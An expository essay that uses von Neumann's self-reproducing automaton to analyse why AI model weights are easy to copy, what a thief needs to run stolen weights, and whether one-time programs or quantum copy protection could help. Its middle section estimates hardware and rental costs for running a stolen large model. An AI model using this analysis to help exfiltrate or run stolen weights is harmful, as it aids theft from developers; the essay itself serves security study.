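# Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton as a model for securing AI model weights against copying

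## Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton and AI model weights

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. His design, the self-reproducing automaton, contains a string of symbols, called the description, that specifies the machine. The automaton uses the description in two ways. One part interprets it and builds the machine it specifies. Another part copies the description without interpreting it, and the copy goes into the new machine. The weights of an AI model, the numbers it learned in training, also have two uses. A computer reads them to run the model, and it can also copy them to another disk or another building, like any other file.

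A company that sells access to a model needs the model's weights to be read constantly but wants them copied only on its own terms, since anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without permission. This raises the question of whether the owner of a string can prevent it from being copied when the system works only if something reads it. Von Neumann had no reason to ask this, since he wanted his automaton's tape to be copied and nobody owned it. Little has been published comparing his automaton to AI weights, so most of the security implications are inferred from his work rather than stated in it. His design is still a good place to start because it assigns reading and copying to separate parts of the machine.

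### A machine that must contain its own plan

Living things reproduce without losing complexity, and over long stretches of evolution they have become more complex. One would expect machines that build other machines to become simpler with each generation. As von Neumann argued in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena in September 1948, such a machine seems to need a complete description of the machine it builds, as well as equipment to interpret the description and carry out the work. The parent would then have everything the offspring has and more. A lathe, for example, is more complicated than the parts it turns out.

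A machine meant to build a copy of itself faces a regress. It must contain a full plan of itself, but the plan is part of the machine, so the plan must include a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

The same difficulty shows up in plain arithmetic. From 1952 von Neumann worked on a version of the automaton that occupies an endless square grid. Each cell of the grid is in one of 29 states, and at each tick of a clock it takes a new state that depends on its own state and those of its four neighbours. A machine in this setting (a cellular automaton) is a pattern of cells. Von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, a book that his colleague Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death, counted the cells that a description needs. Suppose the machine fits into a rectangle α cells wide and β cells high. The description lists the state of every cell, which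 takes αβ numbers, and adds six numbers for the size of the rectangle and the place where the new machine should stand. Commas separate the numbers and a full stop ends the list. Even if each number took up only one cell, the total would be

(αβ + 6) + (αβ + 5) + 1 = 2αβ + 12

cells, more than twice the area of the rectangle. The plan cannot fit inside the machine it describes, and enlarging the machine only lengthens the plan.

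One possible solution is a machine that inspects itself and copies what it finds. Von Neumann thought this would very likely fail, partly because a working machine, unlike a passive description, reacts when probed. He instead let the plan omit something.

### The 1948 design

The lecture places the automaton in an imaginary reservoir where large numbers of elementary parts float. About a dozen kinds of part are enough. The automaton picks up parts and joins them. A description is itself a chain of these parts and serves as a marked tape. Von Neumann called it an "instruction" and labeled it I. He then defined three devices.

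- **A, the constructor.** Given the description of any automaton, A builds that automaton out of the floating parts.
- **B, the copier.** Given any description, B makes a second one identical to it. Von Neumann compared B to the office machine that reads one punched tape and punches another.
- **C, the control unit.** C first sets A to work on a description, then sets B to copy the same description, then inserts the copy into the automaton that A has just built. Finally it cuts the new automaton loose.

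Together, the three make a machine D = A + B + C. D does nothing until someone inserts the description of another machine X. D then builds X and supplies it with a copy of that description.

The last step is to write a description of D, called I_D, and insert it into D. The result is E = D + I_D. When E runs, A follows I_D to build a second D, which does not yet contain a description. B then copies I_D, and C inserts the copy into the new D. This produces another D + I_D, so E has reproduced itself.

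E can make another E without circularity because the description it contains, I_D, describes only D, not E. D contains no description, so it is fully defined before anyone writes I_D, and writing I_D does not change it. The offspring gets its description from the copier, which needs no plan of the string it copies. Von Neumann made the point another way in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He had defined A, B and C in terms that apply to any machine X, and only afterwards chose A + B + C as X.

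Size is no longer an obstacle either. I_D is still larger than D, but D now only has to contain a copier instead of specifying I_D, and a copier of fixed size can duplicate a string of any length. Von Neumann singled out this copying as the step that overcomes the rule that a parent must exceed its offspring.

The description can be copied either before or after it is used for construction. In the Illinois lectures, the copier first turns one description into two. The constructor then uses up one as it builds, and the control unit attaches the other to the offspring. Burks pointed out that this leaves the parent without a description unless the copier makes three. In the 1948 order, construction comes first and the parent keeps its description, but construction must leave the description intact because the copier needs it afterwards.

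Because the copier duplicates whatever string it finds, it also duplicates errors. Von Neumann considered a description that specifies both D and another machine F, so that the automaton reproduces and also builds F as a by-product. A random change in the part of the string that specifies F passes to every later generation, and the descendants still reproduce but make something slightly different. A random change in the body of one machine isn't copied, because it isn't in the string, and in most cases it stops that machine from reproducing.

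*From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, calls the central trick the "dual use of the information tape". The phrase also suits model weights. "Dual use" here means that one string is both interpreted and copied, whereas in AI policy it nearly always means that a technology has both civilian and military uses.

Living cells use DNA in the same two ways. A cell transcribes stretches of its DNA into RNA and translates the RNA into proteins. Before dividing, it also replicates the DNA, and this copying does not depend on what the sequence codes for. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that von Neumann drew this distinction several years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953. In the 1948 lecture, he remarked that I_D has roughly the function of a gene and that B performs the basic act of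 reproduction, the duplication of the genetic material. But he thought a real gene probably holds only "general pointers, general cues", whereas I_D is complete.

### Working versions

Von Neumann died in 1957 with the cellular design unfinished. The machine and its tape were estimated in 1955 to need about 200,000 cells, far more than any computer then could simulate. Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili published the first implementation in 1995, adding three states to von Neumann's 29 so that signals could cross. Their machine has 6,329 non-empty cells in its body and 145,315 in its tape, and takes about 63 billion steps to reproduce once. That would take two years at a thousand steps a second, and neither of them had seen the machine finish by the time of publication. Golly, a program for running cellular automata, includes the pattern, described there as the first implementation of von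 Neumann's idea. Since 2008, a faster algorithm has cut the running time to minutes on a desktop computer.

*An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, by Pesavento, describes how the machine uses one tape for both copying and construction. A single reading head scans the tape several times, and the wiring behind the head differs from one scan to the next. During the copying scan, the machine handles each binary digit separately. A 0 moves the writing arm along by one cell, and a 1 makes the arm leave a mark as it moves. During the construction scan, the machine collects the digits in groups of five and passes each group through a set of decoders, which turn it into a movement of the arm or a new cell of the offspring. The group 11011 is a switching signal that advances a counter and opens or closes gates elsewhere in the machine. In a demonstration with a short tape that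 described only a simple loop of cells, the copying scan began at step 168,036 and construction at step 322,390.

The automaton uses the same reading head to interpret its tape and to copy it, so disabling the head to stop the copying would also stop construction. A designer could instead leave out the copying circuits behind the head. Pesavento released two other constructors of this kind, which build whatever their tapes describe but cannot reproduce because they cannot copy a tape. Such a machine can use a tape without being able to duplicate it, which is roughly what the owner of a model would like. But the restriction applies only to that machine, and a second machine with a working copier could still read the tape and duplicate it.

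Later designers made the tape much shorter. In 2012 William Buckley and Adam Goucher produced a machine with a tape of 8,920 cells and a cycle of about 180 million steps. Goucher's account of it, in cp4space's *Self-replication*, attributes the shorter tape to better encoding. The tape uses three symbols instead of two, with one or two symbols for common instructions and up to ten for rare ones. The designers also added superfluous cells to the body to make its description more regular and therefore easier to compress. This encoding needs a more elaborate decoder, which the tape must also describe, but the tape is still shorter overall. The length of a description therefore depends a good deal on the constructor that reads it. A constructor with a different decoder could not use the 8,920 symbols, although any copier for three-symbol tapes could duplicate them.

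Self-reproduction does not require a universal constructor. Christopher Langton's loop, from 1984, is a small ring of instructions that can do little except make more rings. Like von Neumann's automaton, it both executes and copies its instructions. *Fully self-directed replication* (cp4space, 2018) suggests counting these uses. To make one offspring, the loop executes its instructions four times, once for each side of the new ring, and copies them once, which the article writes as 4E + 1C. Von Neumann's 1948 cycle would be 1E + 1C. Other patterns multiply with no E at all. Under a rule due to Edward Fredkin, for example, every pattern multiplies because the rule does the copying without any contribution from the pattern.

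### What model weights are

The other string in the comparison, a model's weights, is much longer. A modern language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The operations are mostly multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers by which the network multiplies. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text, until the predictions are good. Afterwards, they stay fixed in ordinary use. The program that carries out the arithmetic is fairly short, and such programs are often public. Nearly everything a developer has paid for in training is in the weights.

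Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software turns each token of the user's text into a list of numbers and sends these lists through the network layer by layer, multiplying them by each layer's weights. The network then outputs a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software uses the scores to pick one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next. An answer of five hundred tokens takes about five hundred passes through the network.

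A model may use only some of its weights in each pass. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card of a large Chinese model, lists 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers. Most of them are in blocks called experts, 896 to a layer, and the network selects 16 of these for each token, along with two that it always uses. Processing one token involves about 104 billion weights, under four per cent of the total. The network may select different experts for the next token, so the operator has to keep all the weights available.

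An inference server does this work. When it starts, it copies the weights from storage into the memory of its processors, usually across several chips, because no single chip can hold a model of this size. The weights then stay in memory, and the processors read them continually. At four bits per weight, 104 billion weights take up about 52 gigabytes, and the processors have to read all of that to produce one token for one user. A server usually handles many users' requests together, so one reading serves several of them. Reading the weights does not change them. The server has therefore already copied the weights before the model answers anything, whereas Pesavento's constructor reads its tape in place.

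The weights are stored as a checkpoint, a file or set of files that records the value of every weight at a given moment. Developers save checkpoints at intervals during training so that they don't lose weeks of work to a hardware fault. They then copy the finished checkpoint to the machines that test the model and to each data centre that will serve it. Developers split large checkpoints into several files for convenience. The checkpoint for Kimi K2.6, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, consists of 64 numbered files.

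Developers rarely publish the file sizes of closed models, but open-weight models, which anyone may download, give an idea of the scale. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI put the model's weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, as many as its predecessor. They fill about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and about 1.4 terabytes at four bits, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on the Chinese technology site ITHome. The smaller figure is more relevant if K3.1 Pro follows K3, which NVIDIA describes as trained to work with four-bit weights. Pesavento's tape comes to about 18 kilobytes at one bit per cell, so the four-bit checkpoint is about 77 million times as long.

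Even so, 1.4 terabytes fits on a single hard disk of the kind sold for home computers. Running the model is much harder and takes a rack of expensive processors. 问舟 notes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance of holding such a model in memory.

A server also reads a model's weights far more often per copy than von Neumann's automaton interprets its description. The automaton does this once for each copy it makes. An operator copies the weights onto a server once, and the server then reads them for every token it produces until the operator replaces the model. In cp4space's notation, that is one C followed by many millions of Es.

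## Which part of an AI system matches which part of the automaton

The comparison between model weights and von Neumann's automaton depends on four premises, one for each part of his design:

- Premise 1: the weights are the description.
- Premise 2: the processors and the inference software are the constructor.
- Premise 3: ordinary file transfer is the copier.
- Premise 4: deployment software, together with the staff who operate it, is the control unit.

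Von Neumann did not propose any of these matches. File transfer corresponds closely to the copier. The other matches are looser, and the points where they fail affect how much a thief gains by taking the file.

### Are the weights a description?

Von Neumann's I_D specifies the whole of D, including the constructor that reads the description and the copier that duplicates it. A set of weights, by contrast, contains no plan for a processor and very little information about the program needed to run the model.

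The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 gives an idea of how much the weights alone leave out. vLLM is a widely used inference engine, a program that loads weights and uses them to answer requests. Its developers had to write new parts before it could run K3 efficiently. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains that most of the model's layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text so far, while the rest keep a record that grows with every token, so the engine needed a memory manager that could handle both. It also needed new processor routines and a program to put users' messages into the exact format K3 requires.

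Moonshot AI does publish some code with its weights. *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for the model's successor, includes instructions to turn on a setting that lets Python code from the download run on the user's machine. But the user still has to supply the hardware and either a general software library or an engine such as vLLM.

The biologist Sydney Brenner thought the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had made this kind of mistake about chromosomes. In *What Is Life?* (1944), Schrödinger called them "architect's plan and builder's craft in one". In *Schrödinger wrong, von Neumann right*, an interview recorded in 1994, Brenner objected that chromosomes contain only a description of the means to carry out their program, not the means themselves, and credited von Neumann with getting this right. People make Schrödinger's mistake about AI when they speak of a stolen file of weights as if it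 were a stolen AI system. Weights fit Schrödinger's description even less well because, unlike chromosomes, they don't describe the machinery that reads them.

Schrödinger also made a weaker claim, which Brenner quotes in another part of the interview, Web of Stories' *Schrödinger's belief in calculating an organism from chromosomes*. Schrödinger thought a mind with unlimited insight could tell from the chromosomes alone whether an egg would become a hen or a beetle. Similarly, anyone with a model's weights and architecture (the layout of its layers and the operations in each) could in principle work out its answers with pencil and paper. But someone or something still has to do the arithmetic to produce an answer.

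The best defence of the first premise is von Neumann's remark that a gene probably holds only "general pointers, general cues". If a gene can count as a description while leaving so much out, perhaps weights can too. In the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, Rocha (2025) argues that every description relies on some building blocks it does not describe, and that the more those blocks can do by themselves, the less the description has to specify. A gene gives the order of the amino acids in a protein but not how the chain folds or what the protein will do. Weights similarly leave out the order of the layers and the routines for multiplying. But they aren't vague in the way that cues are, because they fix every one of their numbers exactly and leave out everything else.

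Weights are more like the part of the tape that specifies F, the by-product machine, than like I_D. They specify the useful product, while other people supply the constructor, the copier and the control unit, mostly without this particular model in mind. So the first premise holds only in a reduced form. The weights describe what the system does, but the description works only with equipment that someone has already built to read it.

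### Does inference build anything?

The constructor builds a new machine from parts. An inference server's processors use the weights as numbers in a calculation, which produces text rather than a new machine.

In the 1948 lecture, von Neumann discussed Alan Turing's result that a single computing machine could imitate any other, given a description of it. He adopted the principle but found Turing's machine too narrow for his purpose, because it output a tape of zeros and ones, and he needed a machine that output other machines. An inference server is much more like Turing's machine than like von Neumann's constructor, because it reads a set of weights, carries out the calculation they define and outputs a string of tokens.

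Loading a model onto a server is closer to construction. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes how the company, which rents out processors, loaded K3 onto 32 NVIDIA H100 chips in four machines on 28 July 2026. At the start, each chip had about 78 gigabytes of free memory and held no part of the model. The software spent 41 seconds linking the chips into one group. Over the next five minutes, each chip loaded its share of every layer, which filled nearly 60 gigabytes. The software then reserved memory for users' text and opened the server to requests. The whole process took eleven minutes and turned four general-purpose machines into a working K3 server.

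Von Neumann's constructor builds from elementary parts that it finds floating in a reservoir. The loading software likewise uses chips it did not make, so a data centre full of idle processors is a fair equivalent of the reservoir.

Loading is also a form of copying. The H100s held K3's four-bit weights exactly as Hyperstack had downloaded them. Von Neumann's constructor reads a tape and produces something quite unlike a tape, whereas the loading software mostly produces another copy of the weights in faster memory. The software also does some interpreting. K3's layers contain 96 attention heads, units that work side by side, and pass along lists of 7,168 numbers. The software has to divide both evenly among the chips, and 32 is the largest number that divides both. A program that only copied files would not need this information. But this kind of construction always involves making a copy,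 which is a problem for an owner who wants to allow use and forbid copying.

The second premise has another weakness. Von Neumann's universal constructor can build any machine described in its notation, but an inference engine can run only the architectures its programmers have provided for, which is why vLLM needed new code for K3. In this respect, a new architecture is like a new notation. Rocha points out that such codes are fragile. If a cell's machinery began to assign different amino acids to the same stretches of DNA, the organism would probably not survive, even with its DNA intact. Similarly, a perfect copy of the weights is useless with an engine that arranges them wrongly.

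This gives an owner a reason to guard the inference code as well as the weights. Moonshot AI helped vLLM's developers by publishing its own fast routines for K3's unusual layers. Someone who stole a closed model without its code would lack that help and have to reconstruct the architecture. This probably would not stop a skilled group for long, because weight files normally record the name and dimensions of each block of numbers, which reveals much of the architecture. The code is also tiny compared with the weights, and the servers that run the model need both, so a thief who reaches one may well reach the other.

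### Copying the files

Von Neumann's copier, which he called "nothing more subtle than a 'reproducer'", matches the file transfer tools in an AI system. These tools work the same way whatever the files contain. Each of Hyperstack's four machines needed all 96 of K3's weight files on its own disk, although each would load only a quarter of the model into its processors. The machines downloaded the files at the same time. After about 32 minutes there were four copies, 6.24 terabytes in all, and a script counted 1,560,936,091,448 bytes on each machine.

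Von Neumann's automaton contains its own copier, which a designer could leave out, but a computer file contains none. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), which compares language models with the automaton, explains that copying a file does not count as self-reproduction because it depends on the operating system's copy command. A model's owner therefore cannot prevent copying by removing a copier from the model. Nearly every computer that can hold a checkpoint can duplicate it, and so can a backup service or an engineer with a portable disk. Some AI agents can also operate copying tools themselves.

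The part of the theory that interested von Neumann most, how machines evolve, has little application to weights that are copied exactly. According to Rocha, von Neumann regarded self-replication alone as trivial, since growing crystals do it too. He wanted to know how complex a machine must be before it can evolve, which requires small changes in its description to pass to its descendants. Software can compare a copied file with the original and fetch it again if the two differ, so the thousandth copy of a checkpoint can be identical to the first, leaving no variation for selection to act on.

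Developers change weights by training them further, and later copies inherit the changes, but this is deliberate redesign. Zhang and colleagues find a role for mutation in programs that modify themselves, and they consider physical self-replication irrelevant to language models. Neither point is of much use in stopping a thief, who wants the file unchanged.

### Who controls the copying

Deployment software does much of what the control unit does in the automaton. When a customer of CoreWeave, another cloud company, submits a request to deploy K3, software built on an NVIDIA system called Dynamo sets up the program that receives questions and the programs that run the model. Each running copy needs at least eight chips, and one rack can hold up to nine copies. Hyperstack's procedure requires more manual work. A user must create the four virtual machines and place them on the same private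 network. In Hyperstack's run, the copying came before the construction, the order von Neumann used in his Illinois lectures.

The match fails at the control unit, which is the only part of the automaton that can start the copier. In a data centre, anyone with access to the weight files can usually start a copier without using the deployment software. A company may therefore have strict rules about who can launch a new server and still have its weights stolen through an ordinary file transfer.

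The match also fails once the copy is finished. Von Neumann's control unit separates the offspring from the parent, which then has no control over it. A company that starts another server, however, can still count it, update it or switch it off. Theft is closer to von Neumann's last step, since it produces a copy outside the control of the system it came from.

The automaton's control unit carries out the same sequence whenever it has a description to work on. Deployment staff, by contrast, can decide whether to make a new copy. The model's owner can therefore set a policy for those decisions, but it affects only copies made through the approved route.

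### What a thief needs besides the file

A stolen checkpoint does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable hardware, so the harder that hardware is to get, the better protected the owner is. K3, one of the largest models anyone can download, can again serve as the example.

vLLM's developers recommend eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X chips. The model barely fits on a single machine with eight B300s. With the slightly older B200, it needs at least 16. Hyperstack's run used 32 H100s, a still older chip that vLLM's developers had not listed for K3. Hyperstack has a commercial interest in showing that its H100s can do the job, but it published detailed logs, and the server answered questions, used tools and read an image.

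Rents for these chips are public. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives prices for late November, and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the transaction price and the higher advertised price for mid-October. Hyperstack paid less in July by using spare capacity that the provider can take back at any time. Multiplying the rent per chip by the number of chips one copy runs on gives the cost of running that copy.

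| Hardware for one copy of K3 | Rent per chip per hour | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300 | $10.85 | $87 | $760,000 |
| 16 B200 | $9.52 | $152 | $1.3 million |
| 32 H100, spare capacity | $2.00 | $64 | $560,000 |
| 32 H100, transactions | $2.74 | $88 | $770,000 |
| 32 H100, advertised | $3.53 | $113 | $990,000 |

These sums pay for a modest service. Hyperstack's server accepted at most 49 requests at a time. Its advertised limit was about a million tokens of text per request, but according to its log, it had room for 140,352 tokens across all requests together. Northflank, a hosting company, says that Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more processors for serving K3 commercially and has not published a minimum.

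A patient user might manage with much less hardware. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post on Hugging Face, proposes a second-hand server with two AMD processors, 16 channels of ordinary memory and a graphics card, instead of a cluster costing more than $100,000. That memory can deliver about 410 gigabytes a second at best. K3 needs about 52 gigabytes of weights for each token, so the server could produce roughly eight tokens a second, or somewhat more if the graphics card held the weights that every token uses. A 500-token answer would take about a minute. vLLM's developers measured 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 of NVIDIA's newer chips, and 370 with a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead.

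A criminal group could therefore rent the H100s it needs for perhaps $1,500 to $2,700 a day and stop whenever it likes. It would need a cloud account and a means of payment. The cloud company might check the customer's identity, but it would have no obvious way to tell stolen weights from legitimate ones. The group could also sell the weights and leave the buyer to find the chips. Scarce hardware may discourage a casual thief, but it is a weak defence against anyone able to break into an AI company.

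The need for hardware is hardly a defence against a rival AI company. Moonshot AI, for example, sells access to K3 through its own apps and programming interface, so it must already have the processors to serve a model of this size. Any such company could run a stolen model by moving a few dozen chips from other work. Legal risk and the chance of exposure would probably worry it more than finding the hardware.

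A state could probably find the chips for one copy too. Export controls can make advanced processors expensive and hard to buy in large numbers, but they would have to be almost perfect to keep eight B300s or 32 H100s away from a government. Scarcity does limit how many copies the government could run. A thousand copies would take 8,000 B300s, which would cost about $760 million a year at November's rents. That could prevent a state from offering the stolen model to its whole civil service, but a small team could still study the model or use it to look for weaknesses in other countries' software.

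A thief who cannot get the hardware can also keep the file for years and wait for older chips to become cheaper, though by then better models may be free to download.

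## Why something that does not change when read is easy to copy

Someone who steals a company's model weights gets a complete copy and leaves the company's files unchanged. Von Neumann explained why a string that does not change when read is easy to copy, although he was addressing a different question, why an automaton should copy its description rather than copy itself directly.

To copy a block of cells, the copier has to determine the state of each one by sending it a stimulus and registering the reaction. Von Neumann saw that "observing and copying presuppose an unchanging original". In a working machine, a stimulus meant to test one cell may set off others, changing the machine while the copier is still examining it. The copier could then record a combination of cell states that the machine never had.

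A description avoids the problem because its cells are quiescent, meaning they don't change when read. An automaton that works from a description never has to examine a live machine. Von Neumann also suspected that copying by inspection would lead to logical paradoxes of the kind that arise when a definition refers to a list of all definitions, including itself.

About three years earlier, in the Illinois lectures, von Neumann had given a simpler reason. A machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is hard to keep track of which ones the copier has already recorded. A description is a chain, so a copier can work along it from one end to the other. A checkpoint has both advantages, since it is a sequence of bytes and does not change when a computer reads it.

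Von Neumann's full term was "quasi-quiescent", and he added that a description is unchanging "not in an absolute sense, but for the purposes of the exploration". In his cellular design, the reading mechanism sends pulses through one cell of the tape, registers what comes back, and then writes to the cell before moving on. An inference server's main memory works similarly. It stores each bit as a small electric charge. Reading the bit drains the charge, and the chip immediately writes the value back. Software can read the same weights repeatedly because the hardware keeps restoring them.

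A thief who reads the weights leaves no mark in them. Owners can check whether anyone has altered a checkpoint by computing a checksum, a short number derived from its bytes, and comparing it with an earlier result. But reading the file does not change its checksum, so detecting a copy takes other evidence, such as a log of who opened the file, and the owner has to be collecting that evidence when the theft happens.

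### Copying without understanding

A small copier of fixed size can duplicate a description of any length, even though it has no room to store the length of a very long tape, let alone its contents. Von Neumann made this possible by ending the description with a full stop. The copier works through one cell at a time until it reaches the full stop, and it needs to distinguish only a handful of symbols.

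File transfer software does much the same. It reads a block of bytes, writes it to the destination, and repeats this until the end of the file. A few megabytes of working memory are enough to copy 1.4 terabytes. In *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, Rocha describes this as copying the syntax of a description, its sequence of symbols, without access to its meaning.

Someone who doesn't know how a language model works can therefore copy one as accurately as its designers can. Keeping the architecture secret doesn't prevent this. Neither does encryption, because an encrypted file is as easy to copy as any other, so the owner has to rely on the thief not having the key. Understanding matters only to someone who can't access the file and has to reproduce the model by studying its behaviour.

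### A model that keeps learning

The argument depends on the weights staying constant, as they do in ordinary use. Suppose an operator kept training a model while it served the public, and updated the weights every minute. A thief copying the live weights as fast as Hyperstack downloaded K3 would get a file whose first part was half an hour older than its last, a mixture of versions that the model never ran on.

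This resembles von Neumann's difficulty with live machines, but his copier disturbs the machine by examining it, whereas the learning model is changing anyway and the thief's reading has no effect on it. A thief who wants a consistent copy can therefore look for a moment when the weights are still, or create one. An operating system can freeze a program, copy its memory and let it continue, which von Neumann's automaton could not do to a machine it was examining. The operator would also need to save checkpoints regularly, and a thief could use any of them. Even the mixed file might work reasonably well if each update changed the weights only slightly.

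Continual learning makes a stolen copy go out of date. If the model improves every week, a copy taken in January will be well behind by June. This makes the stolen copy less valuable but no harder to steal, and the thief can steal a newer version later.

### If use destroyed the string

The constructor in the Illinois lectures uses up each description it reads, so it can never build more machines than it has descriptions. An owner of model weights might want the same limit, with each copy of the weights usable for only one run.

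If a memory chip did not write back what it had read, generating each token would erase the weights used to compute it. For K3, a 500-token answer would erase about 26 terabytes of weights, and the operator would need a constant supply of replacements. A thief with one stolen checkpoint would get only one token from it, because some of the weights are used for every token.

Even if running a checkpoint destroyed it, a thief could copy it first. Von Neumann's copier also destroys the description it reads, but it writes two new ones, so ten rounds turn one description into 1,024. Someone who has read a string can write it out again even if the original is destroyed. To limit the number of runs, the owner would need a program that people can use without ever obtaining all of it.

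### One-time programs

*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) describes a program that gives its result for one input of the user's choice and then stops working. Software alone cannot do this, because the user can copy the program and run the copy on another input. The design therefore adds a very simple piece of hardware, the one-time memory. It holds two secret keys and a marker bit set to 0. When the user asks for one of the keys, the device checks that the marker is 0, sets it to 1 and outputs the key. After that it gives only an error message, so the user never sees the other key.

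The rest of the program is ordinary software, scrambled by a method based on Andrew Yao's garbled circuits. A garbled circuit runs only with the right set of keys, one for each bit of the input. In outline, an eight-bit input needs eight devices, which hold sixteen keys in total. The user obtains eight of these keys, which work for only one of the 256 possible inputs. The user can copy the scrambled program and the eight keys any number of times, but every copy will produce the same answer, because any other input requires at least one of the eight unread keys.

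Goldwasser and colleagues kept the hardware simple to make it easier to defend. Their security argument holds even if an attacker learns everything the device reads from its own memory. It requires only that the device never leak memory it has not accessed and that the attacker be unable to reset the marker. They also considered a shielded processor that would hold a decryption key and count the runs, but they thought it too complicated, and a leak of that one key would defeat the scheme.

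Even the simple device has not become a product. *One-Time Programs* (2022), a blog post with the same title as the original paper, suggests that one-time programs are not used because the necessary hardware does not exist. It introduces an attempt to build them from hardware already in phones and cloud services.

A large language model would also be very awkward to garble. A garbled circuit has to include every operation in the calculation, and it can be used only once. K3 needs about 104 billion multiplications per token. If each multiplication takes roughly a hundred logic gates and each garbled gate takes 32 bytes, the circuit for one token would take up about 330 terabytes, more than 200 times the size of the checkpoint.

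### Quantum states that cannot be copied

If copying requires an original that stays the same when read, as von Neumann's argument suggests, then an original that changes when read should be hard to copy. Quantum states can change in this way, but a computer can read an ordinary bit without changing it and write it down any number of times. Anyone who has an ordinary program in a form that runs can therefore copy it bit for bit.

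A photon's polarisation is hard to copy because reading it can change it. The polarisation can be vertical or horizontal, to represent 1 or 0, or it can lie along one of two diagonals, to represent 1 or 0 in a second code. Someone who measures the photon in the correct code gets the right bit. Someone who uses the wrong code gets a random bit, and the measurement replaces the original polarisation, so measuring again can't recover the right bit. In a manuscript from 1970, Stephen Wiesner proposed banknotes containing photons of this kind, with only the bank knowing which code applied to each one. According to Aaronson (2011), in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, a forger's chance of turning genuine notes with n photons each into one extra note that passes the bank's test is at most (3/4)ⁿ, which is about three in ten trillion for 100 photons.

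In this work, first presented in 2009, Aaronson raised the new question of whether software could have quantum copy protection. The program would be a quantum state that its owner could run on any input, as often as necessary, but could not turn into two working programs.

Running such a program involves a measurement, but a measurement disturbs a state only to the extent that its result is uncertain. If one result has probability 1 − ε, the user can afterwards restore the state to within √ε of the original. If a program gives the wrong answer once in a trillion runs, each run would therefore disturb it by about one part in a million. In von Neumann's terms, the program would be quiescent for someone who runs it but not for someone who tries to copy it. His definition allows this, since it requires a description to be unchanging only for a particular kind of exploration.

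Storing a program in a quantum state does not protect it if a user can work out the whole function from its answers. A pirate with unlimited computing power can break any scheme, so security has to rest on the assumption that certain calculations are too hard. Aaronson's general proof also relied on an oracle, an imaginary device that anyone can use but nobody can look inside, and it covered only pirates who more than double their number of programs. *More is Less* (2026) deals with a pirate who has many copies and wants just one more, but it also uses an oracle.

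*New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) describes a result for the case where there is no oracle and the pirate has the actual code. Under certain assumptions, some programs are then impossible to protect, even though nobody could learn them from their outputs. No method can therefore protect every unlearnable program, so researchers have to work on one class of programs at a time.

The most recent advance comes from *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States* (Behera, Cakan and Goyal, 2026). In its security test, a pirate splits a quantum program between two people, who can then no longer communicate and each receive an input. The scheme is secure if having the program barely raises their chance of both answering correctly. Under this test, the paper gives the first security proof for point functions that does not use an oracle. Point functions, very simple programs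 that Aaronson singled out in 2009, accept one secret string and reject everything else, like a password check. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem called Learning with Errors is hard to solve and that indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, exists.

Their method also covers "puncturable" programs, which are roughly programs from which someone can remove the answer to one input without the rest of the program revealing it. Many cryptographic functions are puncturable. A language model almost certainly isn't, because anyone who found one question blocked could rephrase it. The strongest results so far therefore don't appear to apply to language models, even in theory.

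A simpler idea is to protect the weights as data and leave the program alone. *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026) describes a way to encrypt a single bit in n qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, so that two people who split the ciphertext cannot both recover the bit, even if both later receive the key. With 40 qubits, their chance of both being right exceeds one half by at most about one in two million. The proof does not assume that any calculation is hard, and later work extended the method to messages of any length. But the protection would end when the weights are decrypted, because an inference server needs them as ordinary bits, which are as easy to copy as before.

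### Selling runs instead of copies

Quantum states can also replace Goldwasser's memory device. Gunn and Movassagh (2024), in *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm*, propose a small quantum token that signs one input. For a one-bit input, measuring the token one way produces a signature for 0, and measuring it in an incompatible way produces a signature for 1. Either measurement destroys the chance of getting the other signature. Longer inputs need several such states. The user also receives an obfuscated version of the program, which can be run but reveals nothing about its contents. The program answers only inputs that have a valid signature.

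The obfuscated program consists of ordinary bits, so anyone can copy it, but the copies are useless without tokens. A token's size does not depend on the program's size, and the program can run on an ordinary computer. Gunn and Movassagh mention generative AI as a possible use. The scheme has one advantage over copy protection for a model's owner, who can charge for each run without operating a server.

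A quantum one-time program works only if its answers are sufficiently random. According to *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024), Anne Broadbent, Gus Gutoski and Douglas Stebila had already ruled out quantum one-time versions of any program that always gives the same answer to the same input. When the answer is certain, measuring it hardly disturbs the quantum state, so the user can reverse the calculation and try another input. The same property makes copy-protected programs reusable. A model writing a long story with some randomness in its choice of words might be random enough for a one-time program, but the same model answering yes or no would not.

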